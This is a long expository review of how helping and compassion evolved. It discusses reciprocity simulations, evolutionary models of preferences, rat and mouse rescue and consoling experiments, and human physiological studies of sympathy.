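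According to Piccinini and Schulz, an animal can cope with the problem if it has some mechanism whose choices correlate reasonably well with the animal's reproductive success. They conclude that selection must favour rules of thumb that work well enough most of the time, such as "help offspring in need", because animals cannot solve the problem exactly.

Helping in every case can increase fitness more than judging each case, if the judgement is sometimes wrong. Suppose a woman hears ten infants crying in a month, and comforting each one lowers her fitness by 1 unit. Nine are the children of relatives or close allies, and comforting any of them also adds 3 units to her inclusive fitness. Comforting the tenth adds nothing. If she comforts all ten, she gains 27 − 10 = 17 units. With perfect judgement she would ignore only the tenth and gain 27 − 9 = 18, just 1 unit more. If she ignored the tenth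 but also, by mistake, one of the nine, she would gain 24 − 8 = 16, which is less than she gets by comforting all ten.

The best kind of rule depends on the animal and its surroundings. Social insects mostly manage with rigid, automatic responses. Piccinini and Schulz argue that an inborn desire to help is more efficient when the situation is easy to recognise and help takes little effort and is valuable, but the right way of helping varies too much for a reflex. A sick child, for example, may need food, warmth or carrying. If local conditions affect whether helping is wise, such as how many companions take food without sharing any, an animal does better to learn whom to help. Learning is most useful when those conditions change between generations but stay fairly constant within one lifetime. Deliberately calculating one's own advantage is the most flexible and most demanding method, and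 it suits a simple exchange of favours under known rules.

Piccinini and Schulz acknowledge that their argument is not conclusive. It is about which mechanisms would be efficient, and nobody has measured how much time and energy the alternatives would have taken an ancestral brain, or how many mistakes they would have caused. The weaker conclusion, that no animal could solve the problem exactly, seems hard to dispute.

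### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Any rule of thumb leads to mistakes, and some do much more harm than others. Suppose that helping a stranger lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit but secures a relationship worth 20 units if the two meet again. If p is the chance of meeting again, the average change in fitness is 20p − 1, which is a gain whenever p is greater than 0.05. At p = 0.1, the helper loses 1 unit nine times in ten and gains 19 the tenth time, for an average gain of 1. Someone who observed only a few of these cases would probably see only losses. False alarms in pain have a similar explanation.

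In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues used computer simulations to test whether selection would produce such a policy. Each population had 500 agents and evolved for 10,000 generations. Each generation, agents met in random pairs. Some pairs interacted only once, while others had a fixed chance of continuing after each round. In each round an agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to provide its partner with a larger benefit. Cooperators played tit-for-tat and defectors never helped. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations. The simulations included no relatives, gossip or competition between groups, so only direct repayment could favour cooperation.

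Before choosing, each agent saw a number that was a clue to whether its pair was one-off or repeated. Numbers tended to be higher in repeated pairs, but the two distributions overlapped by 13% to 62%, depending on the run. The researchers also varied the benefit of help from 1.5 to 10, the average length of repeated interactions from 2 to 100 rounds, and the proportion of one-off pairs from 10% to 90%. They think even 10% is probably about ten times too high for ancestral hunter-gatherers, so these proportions made it harder for generosity to evolve.

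In the first 3,000 runs, the agents used the number and the true proportion of one-off pairs to judge as accurately as they could whether a meeting was a one-off. The trait that evolved was their probability of cooperating after concluding that it was. This probability began near zero, which economists usually consider the best policy. The table gives results for runs in which half of all pairs were one-off and the recipient of help gained three times what the helper lost.

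| Average rounds in a repeated pair | Chance that an agent who believes the meeting is a one-off is wrong | Evolved probability of cooperating anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 87% |
| 10 | 16% | 96% |
| 10 | 7% | 47% |

A short calculation makes the second row less surprising. Suppose the partner is willing to cooperate. If the interaction is repeated, an agent that cooperates earns 10 × (3 − 1) = 20, while one that defects earns 3 in total. If it is a one-off, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. Cooperation therefore gains 17 with probability 0.16 and loses 1 with probability 0.84, an average gain of 1.88.

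In a second set of 3,000 runs, the agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection instead changed how much evidence they needed to believe a meeting was a one-off. They evolved to need very strong evidence, and in typical runs they cooperated in about 60% of one-off meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. The researchers then repeated both sets with agents that accidentally defected 5% of the time and permanently stopped helping any partner who defected once. Generosity still evolved, though less strongly. It failed to evolve mainly where interactions were so short, or help worth so little, that even ordinary reciprocity could not evolve.

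McNally and Tanner criticized the agents as too rigid. A real person can hold back at first and start helping later if the acquaintance continues, and a real partner may forgive the slow start. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that such strategies would weaken selection for generosity but argued that they would not change its direction. In some cases, however, the direction would change. If second chances reduced the value at stake in the earlier example from 20 to 5, helping would bring a net gain on average only when p was greater than 0.2, so a helper with a 0.1 chance of another meeting would lose on average. Zimmermann and Efferson add that the agents cannot respond to new information about how long a relationship will last.

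Zimmermann and Efferson also argue that the behaviour that evolves is exactly what an unbiased, rational agent would choose. This seems right. An agent that helps at p = 0.1 is making a good bet given the information it has, and its behaviour departs from fitness only in that most of its bets lose. The simulations can therefore explain a great deal of help that is never repaid, but they do not produce agents that help when helping is clearly a bad bet.

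### When the motive itself evolves

A motive can also depart further from fitness, by making a person choose what is worse for her even when she knows all the relevant facts. Economists have studied this with models in which people do whatever they most want, their choices determine their material payoffs, and the payoffs determine which wants become more common. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of this work. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) used the approach to ask when a concern for other people's success could survive. They published a revised version in 1998, and 鵜野's Japanese-language review, *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, works through its proofs.

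Imagine two neighbours who fish from opposite banks of a stream, each driving some fish towards the other. If x is the first neighbour's effort and y is the second's, the first receives

**x(m + ky − x)**

and the second receives y(m + kx − y). Here m is the basic return on effort, k is the amount that one neighbour's effort adds to the return on the other's, and the last term reflects the growing cost of working harder. A selfish fisher chooses the effort that maximises his own payoff. A caring one maximises his own payoff plus a times his neighbour's, where a is a weight between 0 and 1. His best effort is then

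**x = [m + k(1 + a)y] / 2**

The larger a is, the harder he works, because he also counts the fish he sends across the stream.

Bester and Güth assume that each player knows how much the other cares. If k is positive, one weight is stable, in the sense that when everyone has it, anyone who cares more or less does worse:

**a = k / (2 − k)**

With k = 0.5 the stable weight is 1/3, so people value a neighbour's payoff one third as much as their own. The table shows the payoffs, in units of m², for carers with this weight and for selfish players. The last two rows do not assume that motives are visible.

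| Pair | Carer's payoff | Selfish player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | – | 0.444 each |
| Two carers | 0.469 each | – |
| One of each, motives visible | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| A carer whom his selfish neighbour takes to be selfish | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| A selfish player whom his caring neighbour takes to be a carer | 0.445 | 0.473 |

A lone carer whose motive is visible earns 0.446, less than his selfish neighbour. But most selfish people in that population deal with one another and earn only 0.444, so caring spreads. The carer gains because his neighbour, knowing he will work hard and drive more fish across, finds it worthwhile to work harder too, which drives more fish back. Once everyone cares, a selfish newcomer earns 0.465 while the carers earn 0.469 with each other, so selfishness cannot return.

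If motives are hidden, the neighbour has no reason to react. The lone carer still does the extra work but earns only 0.441, less than selfish people earn with each other. A selfish person who passes for a carer earns 0.473, more than the carers do, so caring disappears. Bester and Güth rely here on the economist Robert Frank's argument that breathing, tone of voice and facial muscles often reveal people's feelings. The argument is plausible for compassion, which has visible signs, but a good actor would benefit from copying them.

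The result also depends on the kind of interaction. Suppose the two neighbours fish the same small pool, so that each one's catch reduces the other's and k is −0.5. A carer holds back to leave some fish for his neighbour, who responds by taking more. Two selfish players earn 0.160 each. When a carer with a weight of 1/3 has a selfish neighbour, the carer earns 0.157 and the neighbour earns 0.167, even though the motive is visible. Only selfishness is stable in interactions of this type.

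Akçay and colleagues (2009) modelled two individuals who adjust their behaviour to each other as they interact, so each individual's motives can influence the other through their actions. They found that concern for a partner's payoff could be stable without kinship or any special group structure, especially if the partners' efforts reinforced each other.

Alger and Weibull (2013) assumed that people cannot see each other's motives but meet others like themselves more often than by chance. The stable motive in their model combines self-interest with a concern to do what would be best if everyone did it. The weight on this concern equals the extra chance that a person with a rare motive meets someone who shares it. If people meet at random, this weight is zero and only self-interest survives. If the extra chance is 1/3, everyone in the fishing example works exactly as hard as the carers did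 when their motives were visible, and earns 0.469. A selfish newcomer would earn only 0.465, because he would often meet someone as selfish as himself. However, a person can ask "what if everyone did this?" without feeling anything for her neighbour, so this is a model of a moral rule more than of compassion.

In the fishing model with visible motives, carers do well because they don't pursue their own payoff in each encounter. A carer paired with another carer could raise her payoff from 0.469 to 0.473 by secretly working a little less. But if others could tell that she was the sort of person who did this, they would work less in response, and her payoff would fall to 0.465. Selection can therefore favour a motive that ignores some profitable chances, even when those chances are easy to calculate. How much this mattered in human evolution depends on how well people could judge one another's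 motives and how often their efforts reinforced each other, which can't be determined from the models.

### Help that lowers fitness

These ideas suggest several explanations for help that actually reduces the helper's fitness. It may be a tolerated error, an occasional loss from a policy that raises fitness on average. It may be a mismatch, where the policy raised fitness in the conditions in which it evolved but no longer does. It may be a by-product of a response that selection favoured for another reason, as the whiteness of bones is a by-product of the calcium that makes them hard. Or people may have learned to help from a community whose norms spread through cultural selection.

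Tolerated error and mismatch are easy to confuse because the same rule can produce both. In the earlier example, a helper who has a 0.1 chance of meeting a stranger again gains 1 on average, so her losses are tolerated errors. If she follows the same rule in an airport, where the chance might be 0.01, she loses 0.8 on average, which is a mismatch.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Tolerated error | People should help less as the chance or the value of a future relationship falls |
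| Mismatch | The same rule should still pay where people live in small, stable groups |
| By-product | Help should follow resemblance to the original trigger, such as an infant's cry, even where no return is possible |
| Culturally selected norm | Help should differ between communities, and immigrants' children should help as the locals do |

Krasnow and Delton explain generosity to strangers as a combination of tolerated error and mismatch. Tipping in a foreign restaurant brings no return from relatives, the waiter or anyone at home. But people's biases evolved in a world where they could seldom be sure that they would never see someone again. Krasnow and Delton consider an anonymous, one-off experiment as unnatural as contraception, and they don't count subjects giving money away in one as evidence against ordinary theories of reciprocity. Qirko's *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories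 of Human Cooperation* describes this as a widely held position, in which costly cooperation results from evolved thinking that misfires in novel environments.

Others think that culture is necessary. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argues that uncertainty about future meetings explains people's psychology for following norms better than it explains one-off cooperation. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied with the example of a man you meet at an airport and will probably never see again. You lose only a little by being kind to him, but may lose a great deal if you are not. The models in *Super-additive cooperation* are a problem for both sides. In them, when people can vary how much they give instead of just choosing whether to help, neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports one-off cooperation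 on its own.

Experiments have not settled the dispute. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) report in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* that people donate less when they have stronger signs that their choice is truly private. This fits tolerated error, because the signs make generosity less likely to benefit the giver. It would equally fit a norm of being generous where others might find out. They also observe that researchers have attributed generosity to group-selected norms without checking whether subjects gave more to members of their own group. People who favour their own group seem to do so because they expect its members to be generous in return.

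A better experiment would separately vary the chance of meeting again, the value of the relationship and the local norm. If tolerated error explains people's generosity, they should be more generous when the relationship is valuable, even if they are unlikely to meet again. If people are following norms, their generosity should depend on what the community expects, even when following the norm cannot benefit them.

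Compassion for the dying is harder to explain as a tolerated error. A person sitting with a dying stranger can see that he will never repay her. Onlookers may admire her, but people also comfort the dying when nobody else is there. If uncertainty about the future sustained compassion, it should weaken as death became more certain. If compassion is a by-product of a response to helpless young, it should depend on how much the person is suffering and how helpless he seems. Delton and colleagues simulated favours between people able to return them, so their results have little bearing on this kind of help.

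Adoption doesn't necessarily reduce the adopter's fitness. An aunt who adopts her niece may raise her own inclusive fitness. A couple who can't have children lose little reproductively by adopting, and an older adopted child may help look after younger children in the family. Adoption is harder to explain when a couple take in an unrelated baby and have fewer children of their own as a result.

Herring gulls that accept strange chicks soon after their own hatch are making an error that selection has not removed, because such mix-ups are rare at that stage. Human adopters know that the baby isn't theirs, but this may make little difference if parental attachment depends on holding and feeding a baby every day. Among people who lived in small groups, a baby that someone cared for daily would usually have been her own or a relative's. On this view, modern adoption is a mismatch, because agencies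 can now place a child with unrelated people from far away. It could also be a by-product of parental tenderness that was never common enough, or harmful enough to adopters' own reproduction, for selection to remove. Local norms also influence who adopts and whom they adopt.

Comparing adopters with similar couples who did not adopt would show whether adoption reduces the number of children they have themselves. Records from small-scale societies would show how often people adopted non-relatives. Mismatch would become more plausible if such adoptions were rare, and less plausible if they were common and clearly reduced the adopters' own reproduction. Researchers could also test whether the motive to care responds to closeness by examining whether attachment depends more on the child's age at arrival and the hours of care than on relatedness. That would help to identify the mechanism, but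 it would not distinguish a mismatch from a by-product, because both explanations allow the same mechanism.

Experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues, which de Waal describes, show that chimpanzees will help members of another species. At a sanctuary in Uganda, chimpanzees watched a person they barely knew reach through the bars for a stick that was too far away. They handed it over whether or not they received a reward, even when they had to climb a couple of metres to get it. De Waal acknowledges that sanctuary chimpanzees may simply have learned to be nice to the species that feeds them. In a further experiment, the chimpanzees also released a chain so that another chimpanzee could enter a room with food, although they got none of the food themselves. These acts took little effort, so they are evidence of a broad readiness to help, but hardly of help that lowers fitness.

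People sometimes sacrifice much more to rescue animals. This is more likely to be a by-product of how people respond to human infants. Tolerated error is a weak explanation, at least in its simple form, because anyone can tell an injured fawn from a baby. But the young of many mammals also have large eyes, move clumsily and cry when they are in trouble, so a response to infants could easily extend to them. Selection would have narrowed the response only if the effort saved on animals outweighed the harm from occasionally ignoring a child. Our ancestors could seldom do much for a wounded animal and often wanted to eat it, so the saving may have been tiny. If this explanation is right, people who respond strongly to babies should also respond strongly to young animals, and an animal's appearance and cries should affect people's willingness to help more than its usefulness does.

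*Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* cites evidence that many species, including some with nothing like human moral rules, spend valuable resources on helping unrelated individuals, so norms alone would not explain the wider pattern of helping. But norms do seem to affect which animals people pity. Dogs may be treated as family in one place and eaten in another, and a child who moves between the two will probably learn the local attitude. An inherited response to distress could explain why an animal's cry affects people at all, while the rules they grow up with determine which animals they help.

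## How the sight of distress leads to helping

The lost boy's crying leads the woman in the railway station to help only after it changes how she feels. She begins to feel sorry for him, keeps the feeling from overwhelming her and goes over to help. The process can fail at each step. One traveller may not notice the boy, another may notice and feel nothing, and a third may be so upset that he hurries away. Researchers disagree most about how one individual's distress changes another's state, and they have tested their ideas mainly on rodents.

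### Sharing another's state

In 2002 Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed the perception-action model. De Waal places it at the core of all empathy in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008). According to the model, when an observer attends to another's state, her brain automatically activates its own representations of that state, and these prepare matching responses in her body. If she sees a man hit his thumb with a hammer, her brain draws on stored information about her own injuries, and she may wince and pull back her hand. The match should be closer if she has had a similar injury, resembles the man or knows him well.

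Several findings support this part of the model. The anterior insula, a brain region, is active both when people are disgusted and when they see someone else looking disgusted. People's facial muscles respond to pictures of expressions that appear too briefly to be seen consciously. Mice react more strongly to their own pain when they see a cagemate in pain, but not when the other mouse is a stranger.

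But sharing another's state need not lead to helping. In the 1960s Jules Masserman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food, then arranged for one chain to also give a companion an electric shock. Most of the monkeys came to prefer the other chain, which delivered less food, and one stopped pulling either chain for twelve days. De Waal acknowledges that they may simply have been avoiding the unpleasant arousal they felt when the companion reacted.

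Frans de Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll, in which abilities that evolved later surround older ones. The innermost layer is emotional contagion, as when one newborn's crying makes the others in the room cry. Contagion can make things worse for the sufferer. When an adult rhesus monkey punishes an infant, the infant's screams can upset other infants so much that they pile on top of it, apparently for their own comfort.

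The next layer is sympathetic concern, in which the observer takes some account of the other's situation and tries to improve it. This requires recognising that the distress belongs to someone else. The best-documented example is consolation, in which a bystander comforts an animal that has just been in a fight. In hundreds of cases among chimpanzees, bystanders touched victims more often than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more often than victims of mild ones. Bystanders who only wanted contact after the excitement would have had less reason to favour the victims. When de Waal wrote his review, it was still unclear whether the contact calmed the victims.

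The outermost layer is empathic perspective-taking, which allows the helper to work out what the other needs. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom spent more than ten minutes trying to pull a tyre containing water off a log, but at least six heavy tyres were in the way. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old she had once looked after, pushed those tyres off one by one and carried the one with water to her upright, without spilling any. De Waal admits that such stories can be interpreted in more than one way. He adds that understanding another's point of view without emotional engagement could just as easily help a torturer.

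### Compassion as an extension of parental care

De Waal thinks that sensitivity to others' emotions began with parents who had to respond to their young. Preston and Daniel Batson have since argued that the mechanism for helping adults is still largely the one that makes parents look after infants. Preston models helping on the way a mother rat retrieves a pup that has strayed from the nest. Female rats that have never given birth tend to avoid pups at first, but most begin to care for them after several days together. Preston therefore thinks that an observer helps when the urge to approach is stronger than the urge to avoid, which is more likely if the victim is helpless, the need is urgent and the observer knows what to do. Batson thinks that humans can extend parental tenderness to anyone whose welfare they value.

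The two accounts are compatible, since a parent might respond to a baby partly by sharing its distress. But they make different predictions about who will receive the most help.

| | Perception-action model | Parental-care account |
|---|---|---|
| Who arouses the strongest response? | Those most similar or familiar to the observer | The helpless, especially those who look or sound like infants |
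| Does it help to have suffered in the same way? | Yes, because it makes the state easier to reproduce | Not necessarily |
| What about the young of another species? | The response should usually be weaker | The response may be strong |

In 2005 Batson and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue. They asked students to read about either a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy recovering from a broken leg. They felt less concern for the fellow student, who was most like them, than for the other three. This favours the parental account, although people may also expect an adult to cope better with a broken leg. The perception-action model can also explain part of the result, because a reader may share a child's pain easily even if she shares a student's more accurately.

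### Rats that free a trapped cagemate

*Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) reports the best-known animal experiment on helping. The experimenters locked a rat in a plastic tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam free around it. The free rat could release the other by pushing hard enough to tip the tube's door over, but nobody trained it to do so. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenters opened it halfway, because in earlier trials some rats had failed at first and then given up. They counted only doors that a rat had opened before that point.

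| Contents of the tube | Rats tested | Rats that became regular openers |
|---|---|---|
| A trapped cagemate | 30 | 23 |
| Nothing | 20 | 2 |
| A toy rat | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing, with a free cagemate behind a perforated screen | 12 | 2 |

Rats with a trapped cagemate took about seven days on average to learn to open the door. At first they opened it in various ways and froze when it fell. Later they nearly always opened it with their heads and no longer froze, so they had evidently come to expect it to fall. All six females learned to open the door, but about a third of the 24 males did not.

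In another test, nine rats each faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. By the second week they opened both equally quickly. They ate 3.5 chips on average and left the rest for the cagemate, whereas rats tested with an empty tube instead of a cagemate ate 4.8. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) discusses a case adapted from this test, in which a hungry rat frees its companion before going for the chocolate, but the rats in the actual test showed no such priority.

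Critics objected that the free rat might simply want company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a tube that opened into a separate arena, so the two rats could not meet afterwards. They tested nine rats that had already learned to open the door, with a cagemate in the tube for about four weeks and with the tube empty for about four weeks, in either order. The rats kept opening the door for the cagemate and eventually stopped when the tube was empty.

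These nine rats had first learned to open the door when it brought them company. Silberberg and colleagues, and later Silva and colleagues, gave inexperienced rats a similar task. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) reports that those rats did not keep opening the door if the trapped rat escaped to a more distant chamber. The nine rats may therefore have continued partly out of habit. Habit can last for a while. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020), rats that had freed a companion in a series of trials went on opening the box when it was empty. But habit does not explain why the nine rats eventually distinguished between an empty tube and an occupied one.

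Nugroho and colleagues also question whether the tube distresses the trapped rat at all. Rats are burrowing animals, and Hachiga and colleagues had earlier found that rats locked in the same model of tube for ten minutes learned to press a lever to get back in. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in a tube during four sessions and then left it open. The rats spent more time in and near it than expected by chance.

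This is a serious objection, because a rat cannot relieve distress that its companion does not feel. However, a rat alone in a bare arena might use even an unpleasant tube as shelter, and choosing to enter an open tube is different from being trapped in one while another rat moves about outside. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded alarm calls in about 15% of their sound samples when a rat was in the tube, compared with 3–5% in the control conditions. On the first day, they identified the trapped rat as the caller in 90% of the samples with alarm calls, and could not tell which rat was calling in the rest. Researchers dispute whether such calls indicate distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues thought the calls were too rare for the free rat to be acting to silence them, but males called in 20–27% of samples in the first three days, so the free rat may still have been trying to stop the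 noise.

*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016) provides better evidence that the free rat's own emotional state matters. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not open one to free a cagemate. So they could open the door, and if they had wanted only company, they should have freed the cagemate too. However, the drug might also have reduced their interest in company, which would weaken this argument.

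Experiments with water have produced a similar disagreement. Sato and colleagues found that rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water but not when the pool was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues also found that rats preferred to release a wet companion rather than a dry one, but after further experiments they attributed the preference to social contact and an attraction to being near the water.

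Rats probably open these doors for several reasons, including company. The drug experiment makes it likely that they also do it in response to the companion's state, but that response could still be selfish. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the free rat acts to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The behaviour alone cannot show what motivates it, since ants also dig and bite at whatever is trapping a nestmate. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue by ants, describes the rats' first attempts as strikingly similar.

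### Comforting and the parental brain

Studies of comforting avoid some of these difficulties because the animal does not have to open a tube. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues studied prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. The researchers removed one vole, gave it mild shocks out of its companion's sight and then returned it. The companion groomed it much more than it groomed a vole that had only been away. Companions also showed a matching rise in stress hormone, though they had not been shocked. They did not groom stressed strangers more than usual, and meadow voles, a less social species, did not console at all. When the researchers blocked receptors for the hormone oxytocin in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in responses to others' pain, the extra grooming disappeared.

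Both animals were already free to touch, so a general wish for contact cannot easily explain why stressed companions received more grooming. The matching hormone levels fit the perception-action model. The role of oxytocin fits the parental account because oxytocin is also important in maternal care.

Mice respond even to an unconscious companion, which shows no distress. In an experiment described in Moran's *In a University of Southern California lab in 2025* (2026), researchers anaesthetised a mouse and put it back in its cage. Its cagemate opened the unconscious mouse's mouth and pulled out its tongue, which widened the airway and helped it recover sooner. The researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that the mice began by sniffing and grooming, and turned to these rougher actions only after the companion had been unresponsive for some time. They stopped when it began to move, and they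 did more for familiar companions than for strangers.

A mouse may benefit an unconscious cagemate without intending to. It may find the motionless body alarming and bite it to find out what is wrong. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that other researchers have proposed similar selfish explanations for rodent rescue, such as avoiding alarm or preparing for a possible threat. The preference for familiar companions is weak evidence against the threat explanation, since an unconscious stranger might equally be a sign of danger. These experiments also suggest that the absence of a normal response may be enough to prompt help, even without a display of suffering.

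Two mouse studies from 2026 looked for the brain circuits behind comforting, and each supports a different account. Weizhe Hong and colleagues studied the medial preoptic area, a small region that *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* calls a major hub for parental behaviour. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain the link. Some neurons in this region became active when a mouse met a stressed adult. When the researchers silenced the neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less. A pathway from this region to the brain's reward system controlled both kinds of care, and both released dopamine there.

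The silencing experiment is the most direct test so far of the parental account, because it shows that comforting adults depends partly on cells that are also involved in caring for young. It does not show whether the cells' role in parental care came first. UCLA Health describes the parental circuit as a scaffold on which evolution built care for adults, but an older circuit for approaching and grooming other animals could have served both purposes from the start. Comparing related species that care for their young but do not comfort adults would help decide between these explanations.

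The second study, *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that mice whose stress matched that of a cagemate in pain groomed the cagemate and licked its injury. The hormone vasopressin, acting on certain neurons in the amygdala, caused both the matching and the care. Those neurons also connect to the reward system, which may explain how an unpleasant cue can lead an animal to approach. Distress would start the response, and the reward from giving care would keep it going. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the study, adds that stress hormone fell in both animals.

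Together, these studies suggest that state-matching and parental circuits are parts of one process in mice. Both involve the reward system, so they may connect there, but nobody has yet shown how they work together. It is also unknown whether people's compassion depends on the same cells.

### Compassion in the human body

People can say what they feel, which makes it easier to distinguish compassion from the distress it may begin with. Goetz and colleagues review studies in which people rated their feelings after an appeal for help. Ratings of "sympathetic", "tender" and "moved" tended to go together, while ratings of "alarmed", "upset" and "worried" formed a separate group. But the same people often felt both. The correlations between the two groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together.

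The two feelings also seem to affect the heart differently. Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues showed young children three films, the first about two children frightened by a thunderstorm, the second about a girl whose pet bird had died, and the third about a girl with a disability who struggled to walk during therapy. The children's hearts beat faster during the first film and slower during the other two. In related studies, children whose hearts slowed were more willing to give up some of their payment for a child in need. Distressing films also produced higher skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal.

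A slower heartbeat fits the idea that compassion turns a person's attention towards the sufferer. However, it is weak evidence that compassion is a distinct emotion, because the heart also slows when people attend closely to something that arouses no compassion. The films also differed in more than the feeling they were meant to produce, since a thunderstorm is loud and sudden. Goetz and colleagues note that sadness usually speeds up the heart, but when they wrote in 2010, no study had directly compared the bodily effects of compassion, sadness and love.

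They also describe evidence about the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and makes its rate vary with breathing. People who looked at 15 pictures of suffering showed more of this variation than people who looked at pictures meant to arouse pride. The more compassion they reported, the greater the variation. A later study gives reason for caution about bodily profiles of emotions in general. In 2018 Erika Siegel and colleagues combined about 200 studies of emotions such as anger, fear and sadness and did not find that each had its own reliable pattern of heart rate, sweating and similar responses.

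The evidence from faces is weaker still. Eisenberg's group counted lowered brows and a forward lean as signs of concern, and these predicted helping. Other researchers showed people photographs of a different expression, with raised, slanting eyebrows. Only 30% of Americans called it compassion, while 37% called it sadness, and in India 17% called it compassion. People recognise sympathy much better through touch. When people tried to convey one of twelve emotions by touching a stranger's forearm, the stranger identified sympathy 57% of the time in the United States and 48% in Spain, compared with less than 8% by guessing. Strangers could also tell it apart from love and gratitude. Compassion may have evolved more recognisable signals in touch than in the face because soothing an infant depends heavily on holding it.

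The evidence that compassion differs from personal distress is fairly good, since the two differ in self-reports, in bodily arousal and in how much people help. The evidence that compassion differs from sadness comes mainly from self-reports and from what causes the two feelings, since people usually feel sadness over their own losses and compassion over other people's.

### When distress does not lead to help

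An observer can feel too little or too much to help. The rats on midazolam probably felt too little. In an experiment by Kalamari and colleagues, which Nugroho and colleagues cite, the observer may have felt too much. The researchers put a rat in a cylinder so small that it could not turn round, and it struggled, urinated and defecated. The other rat could have freed it by pressing a lever, but stayed away from the cylinder. Nugroho and colleagues regard this as evidence against empathy in rats. It could also mean that the trapped rat's panic spread to the observer and overwhelmed it, though the observer may simply have found the struggling rat frightening.

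Something similar happens in people. In one study that Goetz and colleagues describe, children who expressed distress at a baby's crying were less likely to try to soothe it. In another, parents rated how well their children could control their attention and impulses, and teachers judged the children with better control to be more sympathetic up to six years later. People can regulate their distress and still feel it. For example, a nurse who is upset by a burn victim's pain may still be able to change the dressing if she can keep her attention on what he needs.

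People can also shield themselves from the response, for example by covering their eyes when something gruesome is about to happen in a film. De Waal argues that they need to do this because they have already identified with the characters. In his view, people can also control empathy by not identifying with the sufferer in the first place. He thinks chimpanzees must be able to suppress empathy too, since they sometimes kill one another brutally.

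The observer's relationship with the sufferer also changes the response. In a brain-imaging study by Tania Singer and colleagues, people saw someone in pain who had earlier played a game with them fairly or unfairly. Seeing a fair player in pain activated areas of the observers' brains involved in pain. In men, seeing an unfair player in pain activated areas involved in reward instead.

Blame has a similar effect. When researchers asked people about various conditions, blindness, cancer and paraplegia aroused pity, while drug abuse and obesity, which people considered more controllable, aroused anger. Goetz and colleagues cite an analysis that combined 39 studies of helping and 25 of aggression:

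| Relationship | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sufferer's control over the cause, and sympathy | −0.45 |
| Sufferer's control over the cause, and anger | 0.52 |
| Sympathy, and helping | 0.42 |
| Anger, and helping | −0.24 |

A correlation of 0.42 means that differences in sympathy account for about 18% of the variation in helping. Blame therefore matters a good deal, but so do other factors, and closeness can outweigh it. In a life-or-death situation, people were more willing to save a sibling who was to blame for the danger than an acquaintance who was not. When less was at stake, they preferred to help the blameless acquaintance.

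### Whether the biases fit selection theory

Several of these biases support de Waal's view that empathy directs help roughly where kin selection and reciprocity predict. Empathy is strongest towards familiar individuals and past cooperators, who are likely to be relatives or to return a favour, and weakest towards strangers and cheats.

Familiarity provides the clearest match. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal et al., 2014) reports that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of a different one. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth by mothers of another strain helped strangers of the foster strain as adults but not strangers of their own, to which they were genetically closer.

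Like the herring gulls, the fostered rats seem to rely on a cue that usually goes with relatedness, since the animals a rat grows up with in the wild are usually its kin. If selection had given rats a way to detect shared genes directly, the fostered rats should have helped their own strain. The result also fits the perception-action model, in which experience with a type of animal makes its state easier to share.

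The hostility towards unfair players fits reciprocity, since helping someone who has already cheated is likely to be a waste, but the theory doesn't explain why men show it more clearly than women. Blame is harder to explain. Someone who has repeatedly brought trouble on himself may be a poor partner, because he will need help again and have little to give. But a brother's carelessness changes neither his relatedness nor the benefit of helping him, so Hamilton's rule gives no direct reason to blame him for his own misfortune. People may have learned to withhold sympathy from those they blame because their community punishes those who take without contributing.

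Reciprocity has difficulty explaining pity for people who can do little in return. Goetz and colleagues cite studies in which people pitied the elderly and the disabled, whom they saw as warm but not competent, and felt contempt for homeless people, whom they saw as neither. Goetz and colleagues interpret warmth as a sign of a good cooperator, but the parental account explains the pity better, because infants are also helpless and pose no threat. The parental account does not explain the contempt for homeless people, whose need may be just as great.

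Some evidence fits none of these theories easily. Macaque mothers do not comfort their own offspring after a fight, although kin selection should strongly favour caring for them. Perhaps comforting adds little to a young macaque's chance of surviving, or perhaps macaques never evolved the ability to recognise what it needs, and selection cannot favour a response that their brains are unable to produce.

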